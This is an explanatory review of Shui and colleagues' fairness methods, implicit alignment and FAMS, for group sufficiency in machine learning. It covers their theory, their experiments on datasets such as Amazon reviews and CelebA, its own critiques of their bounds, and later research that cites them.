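Compared with ordinary training, implicit alignment reduced the gap by between 43% (law grades) and 79% (incomes). It lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on toxic comments and raised error by 4% on law grades, with no visible loss of performance on the other two.

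The parity methods widened the sufficiency gap on toxic comments and law grades and did not narrow it on incomes. The outcome is correlated with the subgroup in all four datasets, so exact parity and sufficiency conflict. But on CelebA both parity methods narrowed the gap somewhat, so moving partway towards parity does not always make sufficiency worse.

In their abstract, Shui and colleagues claim a "consistently better trade-off" between prediction and fairness. This is harder to defend against the two closer rivals, one-step alignment and IRM v1. On toxic comments, implicit alignment, the new method, has a gap of 0.051 ± 0.012 and one-step alignment 0.048 ± 0.008, with similar accuracy. The differences on CelebA are also within the error bars, and the paper acknowledges that the three methods perform similarly there. On law grades, implicit alignment has a clearly smaller gap than one-step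 alignment but only matches IRM v1, which has a slightly higher prediction error. The income data support the claim best, with a gap of 0.051 ± 0.005 for implicit alignment and 0.077 ± 0.009 for IRM v1. So aiming at sufficiency made a large difference on every dataset, while the more elaborate algorithm helped mainly in regression.

### Separate predictors and group membership

Although the goal is one best predictor for every subgroup, the evaluation uses two, scoring members of the first subgroup with h₀ and members of the second with h₁. Using the model this way requires knowing each person's subgroup at prediction time, which may be impractical or legally sensitive. The results also include no version with κ = 0, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes simply from giving each subgroup its own predictor.

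Simpler alternatives exist if group membership is available. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *10 Years of Fair Representations* that adjusting a finished model's outputs is then provably optimal for allocating decisions fairly. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes one such method for sufficiency. It uses calibrated scores and subgroup membership to choose whom to flag, so that risk is equal across subgroups among flagged people and also among unflagged people. Where decision rules that achieve this exist, their classification gap is zero, and the method selects the one with the lowest expected loss. Shui and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with this kind of adjustment.

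They acknowledge that it handles only two subgroups. In the appendix, they sketch an extension that penalizes the difference between every pair of predictors, but each pair needs its own κ, so ten subgroups would require 45. The third paper takes a different approach to large numbers of subgroups.

### How later researchers have used the work

Shui and colleagues released their code, but two later papers that cite the method did not test it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, mention it once, in a list of methods designed for a specific prediction task. Their experiments compare six other methods, and their guarantee concerns demographic parity. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, list it among methods that must divide people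 into categories to handle attributes such as age. They also define a fair representation as one with similar distributions across groups, which is not what Shui and colleagues aim for.

The two-level structure also suits other fairness criteria. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026), the inner problem estimates the average prediction for each value of the sensitive attribute. The outer problem balances prediction error against variation in that average.

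More recent experiments support the finding that parity can damage sufficiency. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained models whose features had nearly the same distribution in every group. They used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, and made the groups' base rates more unequal by removing positive examples. The difference between groups in how often positive predictions were right grew in all seven cases. On Adult, it rose from 0.18 to 0.49. When their figures for negative predictions are included, the sufficiency gap as Shui and colleagues define it rises from about 0.12 to 0.27. Parikh and colleagues do not discuss the 2022 paper or test a method that aims at sufficiency, so their results support the paper's criticism of parity but not its algorithm.

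Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, make a broader criticism of representations that hide the group. They prove that, when the training and test data have the same distribution, such a representation cannot both remove information that an ordinary model would use and keep everything relevant to the outcome. This does not count against implicit alignment, which lets the features reveal the group. But Jones and colleagues also argue that researchers should test fairness methods under distribution shift. Shui and colleagues trained and tested on parts of the same dataset in each experiment, so they did not establish whether equal scores would still mean equal outcomes in a new population.

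## November 2022 and after: fairness when there are many small subgroups

Implicit alignment, the May 2022 method, compares two subgroups and gives each its own predictor. It does not suit a shopping site with hundreds of reviewers who have each written about a hundred reviews. A model trained on one reviewer's texts would mostly learn chance features of those texts, while a model trained on everyone's could make wrong predictions for reviewers who are unlike the rest. In a paper presented at NeurIPS on 29 November 2022, Shui and colleagues look for a single model that is accurate and also satisfies group sufficiency across many such subgroups.

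### The sufficiency gap and the ideal predictors

Their measure of unfairness differs from the one in the May paper. For a model with scores f(X), the sufficiency gap is

E | E[Y | f(X)] − E[Y | f(X), A] |

For each person, this compares the risk among everyone with the same score to the risk among those with that score in the person's own subgroup. The gap is the average difference. In the clinic example, coughing patients have a 68% risk overall, but 80% in one group and 50% in the other. For patients who don't cough, the figures are 12%, 20% and 6%. The gap across all 200 patients is 0.10. The May definition gives 0.22 for the same rule because it compares the groups with each other, so gaps from the two papers are not comparable.

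Each subgroup also has an ideal predictor, f_A(X) = E[Y | X, A], which is the true risk given a person's inputs and subgroup. Nobody knows it in practice, but it limits the gap. Theorem 4.1 states that

gap ≤ 4 E |f(X) − f_A(X)|

A short argument gives 2 instead of 4. By the triangle inequality, the two risks at a score f cannot be further apart than the sum of their distances from f:

|E[Y | f] − E[Y | f, A]| ≤ |E[Y | f] − f| + |f − E[Y | f, A]|

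A subgroup's risk at a given score is the average ideal prediction for its members with that score. This average differs from f by at most the average distance between those members' ideal predictions and f, because positive and negative differences can cancel out. Averaging over everyone shows that the last term is at most E|f − f_A|. The same reasoning, applied to all the subgroups together, gives the same bound for the term before it. The gap is therefore at most 2E|f − f_A|, which implies the printed result. In their appendix, Shui and colleagues compare both risks with the ideal predictor instead of the score, which loosens the bound by a factor of two in each comparison.

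The theorem helps only when the ideal predictors are similar. Suppose two equally large groups have outcome rates of 0.3 and 0.7, and the inputs carry no information about either the group or the outcome. The best single score for everyone is 0.5, which is 0.2 away from the ideal in both groups, so the gap is 0.2, while the printed bound is 0.8. Any other rule based on these inputs has the same gap, so no training method can reduce it. If the ideal predictors are identical, ordinary training with enough data makes both the error and the gap small. The method is therefore meant for subgroups that are similar but have too few examples for ordinary training to work well.

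### How FAMS works

The algorithm, Fair and Informative Learning for Multiple Subgroups (FAMS), learns a probability distribution Q over the weights of a neural network. Each weight has its own mean and variance. To score a person, FAMS draws several networks from Q and averages their scores.

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, each subgroup a gets its own version of the distribution, Q_a, which minimizes

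average loss on the subgroup's data + λ KL(Q_a ‖ Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The penalty λ keeps a subgroup's version near Q, so the version for a reviewer with few reviews also uses what the model has learned from the other reviewers. The second step moves Q to reduce the average of KL(Q_a ‖ Q) over the subgroups.

For a single weight with mean θ and variance σ² under Q, and θ_a and σ_a² under Q_a, the divergence is

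KL(Q_a ‖ Q) = ½ [ log(σ²/σ_a²) + (σ_a² + (θ_a − θ)²)/σ² − 1 ]

Suppose two subgroups have means of 1 and 3 for this weight and variances of 1. The closest Q has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, which is the subgroups' own variance of 1 plus the squared distance from each subgroup's mean to Q's, also 1. Both divergences are 0.35. Shui and colleagues print the ratio in the logarithm inverted, which would give −0.35, but a divergence can't be negative. Training with the printed formula would also increase Q's variance without limit, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

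The larger variance makes the model's predictions less confident. If the network multiplies an input of 1 by this weight and applies the logistic function, a fixed weight of 2 gives a score of 0.88, while averaging over Q gives about 0.82. The final model uses only Q, so unlike implicit alignment, it does not require a person's subgroup to make a prediction.

In slides for the *OptiML Group Meeting* (2023), a reading group at the South Korean university KAIST, Hanseul Cho raises a question about the second step, which treats the subgroup versions as constants although they depend on Q. The May method used implicit differentiation to account for this kind of dependence.

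The shortcut does more good than harm here, because the two-level problem, taken literally, has a useless solution in which Q has almost no variance around arbitrary weights. Any departure from Q is then penalized so heavily that the subgroup versions stay close to it, and the divergences approach zero however bad the predictions are. Holding the subgroup versions constant makes both steps reduce the same total, the sum over subgroups of loss plus λ KL, which includes prediction error. Minimizing this total with a very large λ amounts to training one random network on everybody's data. With λ near zero, each subgroup gets a separate model and Q just averages them. FAMS works between these extremes, much like the partial pooling that statisticians use for small groups.

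Cho also points out that the paper has no convergence analysis and that storing a version for every subgroup takes a lot of memory. FAMS reduces memory use by training on a random selection of subgroups in each round, 20 of the 200 in the Amazon experiment.

### What the error bound covers

Theorem 5.1 concerns N subgroups with m examples each and losses of at most L. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true loss of the subgroup versions is at most

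average training loss + (L/√(Nm)) Σ √KL(Q_a ‖ Q) + L √(log(1/δ)/(Nm))

The first two terms resemble what FAMS minimizes in its first step, and Shui and colleagues use the theorem to justify that step. But the theorem bounds the error of the subgroup versions Q_a, while the final predictions come from Q. Since losses are at most L, Q's loss on a subgroup can exceed Q_a's by at most L√(KL/2). Adding this term would give a bound for Q, but the term does not necessarily shrink as the data grow.

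The proof also does not cover a Q learned from the same data. It uses Q as the reference distribution in a lemma that requires this distribution to be fixed before anyone sees the data. The theorem therefore holds if Q is chosen in advance or learned from other data. Pentina and Lampert's 2014 work on lifelong learning, which inspired the proof, adds a further penalty to account for a learned reference distribution.

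The authors remark that a large number of subgroups can make up for small ones, which is true of the last term but not the middle one. With 200 subgroups of 100 examples and a divergence of 1 for each, the middle term is 1.41L, more than the largest possible loss. The preceding line of the proof would be more useful, since it gives only 0.07L. The final simplification loosens it by replacing the square root of a sum with a sum of square roots.

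Their bound on the sufficiency gap is looser still. It replaces the distance in Theorem 4.1 with divergences between Q and each subgroup's best distribution, and adds a term for how well the network can represent the ideal predictors. If the two distributions in the one-weight example were the best ones, the divergence part alone would be 1.67, although the gap can never exceed 1. A real network has many thousands of weights, and their divergences add up. The theory gives a reason to bring the subgroup versions closer together, but evidence that this reduces the gap has to come from experiments.

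### The experiments

The main experiment uses Amazon reviews by 200 users and treats each user as a subgroup. Each user has 75 to 400 reviews for training and another 75 for testing, and the model predicts whether a review gave at least four stars. In a second experiment, the model predicts whether online comments are toxic, with four racial subgroups: Black, White, Asian, and Latino and others. Only the first experiment really tests fairness across many small subgroups, since the second has 33,188 training comments for four subgroups.

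Shui and colleagues compare FAMS with five methods, over five runs:

- ERM is ordinary training.
- SNN trains a random network on all the data together, as FAMS would with a very large λ.
- EIIL is Creager and colleagues' invariance method.
- FSCS penalizes any information that the subgroup adds about the outcome once the score is known.
- DRO gives more weight to subgroups with high losses.

On Amazon reviews, FAMS had a gap 3.0 percentage points smaller than ERM's and slightly lower accuracy. On toxic comments, it reduced the gap by 3.0 to 3.5 points with almost the same accuracy as the other methods. In one training run on these comments, reported in the appendix, the gap fell from 11.60% to 5.41% between the fourth and tenth passes through the data, while accuracy rose from 87.87% to 92.10%.

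The Amazon improvement is harder to interpret. All the methods had gaps of roughly 0.20 to 0.26, partly by chance. The gap is estimated by splitting the scores into intervals and comparing outcome rates within each. Suppose 10 of a user's 75 test reviews fall into an interval where half of all reviews are positive. The positive share of those 10 will differ from 50% by 12 points on average, even if the model is perfectly fair. This noise affects every method, so FAMS may still deserve its first place, but how much unfairness remains is unclear.

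The paper also shows the nine users with the largest gaps under ERM. Most of them have smaller gaps under FAMS, but choosing users this way favours FAMS, because some probably had large gaps under ERM only by chance.

The appendix gives exact figures for two smaller experiments, each with men and women as the subgroups. One predicts whether people in the Adult dataset earn over $50,000, using 500 examples per subgroup. The other predicts wavy hair in CelebA photographs, using 200 per subgroup. The figures are percentages averaged over four runs, and the gaps have their standard deviations in brackets.

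| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.38 | 1.096 (0.182) | 79.67 | 7.13 (0.96) |
| SNN | 82.62 | 1.071 (0.220) | 79.79 | 7.12 (0.89) |
| EIIL | 83.27 | 1.018 (0.239) | 79.90 | 6.23 (1.52) |
| FSCS | 83.63 | 1.271 (0.316) | 79.33 | 7.01 (1.88) |
| DRO | 83.48 | 1.056 (0.151) | 79.82 | 6.68 (1.14) |
| FAMS | 83.33 | 0.684 (0.008) | 79.87 | 5.29 (0.67) |

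FAMS cut the gap by 38% on Adult and 26% on CelebA compared with ERM, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The most informative comparison is with SNN, which also averages over random networks but has no subgroup versions. Its gaps were almost the same as ERM's, so the improvement does not come from randomness alone. However, ERM's gap on Adult was already only about one point, which fits the earlier finding that ordinary training often comes close to sufficiency. On CelebA, the difference between FAMS and EIIL is smaller than EIIL's variation between runs. The authors did not compare FAMS with implicit alignment on either dataset, although both have the two subgroups that implicit alignment was designed for.

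Further results mostly support the same conclusion. Shui and colleagues report that FAMS did better than the competing methods with 50, 100, 300 and 400 Amazon users. When they divided the toxic comments by gender instead of race, they found similar gaps for ERM, SNN and FAMS, though FAMS's scores matched the actual risks better.

On Amazon reviews, values of the penalty λ between 0.2 and 1 gave both high accuracy and a small gap. With smaller values, the subgroup versions overfitted their few reviews. At λ = 50, accuracy dropped to 55%. The best solution for such a large penalty should resemble SNN, which was more than 81% accurate, so the model probably stayed close to its random starting point. The authors also attribute the failure to the random initial Q.

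### When another criterion may be better

Shui and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. If the ideal predictors differ substantially between subgroups, their method needs enough data from each subgroup to measure the differences, and small subgroups lack that data. Improving sufficiency may also worsen demographic parity or equalized odds.

In favour of sufficiency, they point out that completely random scores satisfy parity and equalized odds, but not sufficiency if base rates differ. But scores that ignore symptoms can also satisfy sufficiency. If a clinic gave everyone their group's base rate as a score, say 50% in the first group and 20% in the second, the sufficiency gap would be zero. If it then treated everyone with a score above 40%, it would treat all the ill people in the first group and none in the second, which would violate equalized odds. FAMS is unlikely to produce such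 scores when symptoms are informative, since it also minimizes prediction error, but a small sufficiency gap alone does not rule out this kind of harm.

A different advantage of parity is that it does not use the recorded outcome, so bias in the records, as in the Obermeyer case, does not affect it. But it also does not account for real differences in need.

### Reception and later work

Research on group fairness has mostly focused on other criteria, which makes direct comparisons with FAMS difficult. According to *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the most popular are demographic parity and equal opportunity, which is the half of equalized odds that concerns people with a positive outcome.

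In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) study subgroups formed by combining attributes such as sex, race and age. They list FAMS among methods that either do not guarantee fairness for each attribute separately or need demanding adversarial training, in which a second network tries to detect unfairness. The second criticism does not apply to FAMS, which has no adversary.

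The first applies if fairness means parity, which FAMS does not try to achieve. For sufficiency, the average gap between men and women cannot exceed the average gap over all combinations of sex and race, if each combination is weighted by its size. This is because the risk among women with a given score is an average of the risks in the combinations that include women. However, FAMS does not guarantee a small gap on new data, and a small average can hide a large gap in one subgroup.

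Kim and colleagues also show how much smaller subgroups can get. One of their datasets describes 1,994 communities by 18 yes-or-no attributes, which divide them into 1,180 subgroups with fewer than two examples each on average. They argue that nobody can guarantee fairness for every subgroup with so little data. Their method, DRAF, therefore enforces parity only for sufficiently large subgroups and for each attribute separately. On the communities data, it balanced accuracy and fairness for single attributes better than a simple parity penalty or GerryFair, a method that targets the worst-off subgroup. They did not test FAMS, whose smallest Amazon subgroups had 75 training examples.

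The collaborators have continued to treat fairness as a problem of distribution shift. In an essay on responsible machine learning, Shui (2024) argues that if men, women and people of other genders had identical distributions, a model would not discriminate between them under various fairness criteria. Shui concludes that any method for tracking distribution shift could improve fairness, but in experiments by Parikh and colleagues, making the features of different groups look alike widened the sufficiency gap. Shui also sees a difficulty specific to fairness. In a typical shift problem, one simple factor changes, such as the background of a photograph, but people can differ in sex, age, disability, education and many other social factors at once.

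Gezheng Xu, joint first author of the FAMS paper, covered both distribution shift and fairness in a doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy AI Under Distribution Shifts*, the topic of Western University's *Doctoral Public Lecture* (2026). One half concerns adapting a model to a new population when privacy rules prevent access to the original training data. WADN, the 2021 method, could not be used in that situation because it trains on source and target data together. The other half includes FAMS and Xu's Bias-Guided Generative Network. FAMS requires the protected subgroups to be chosen in advance, while the network looks for underrepresented subgroups that a model may be treating unfairly.
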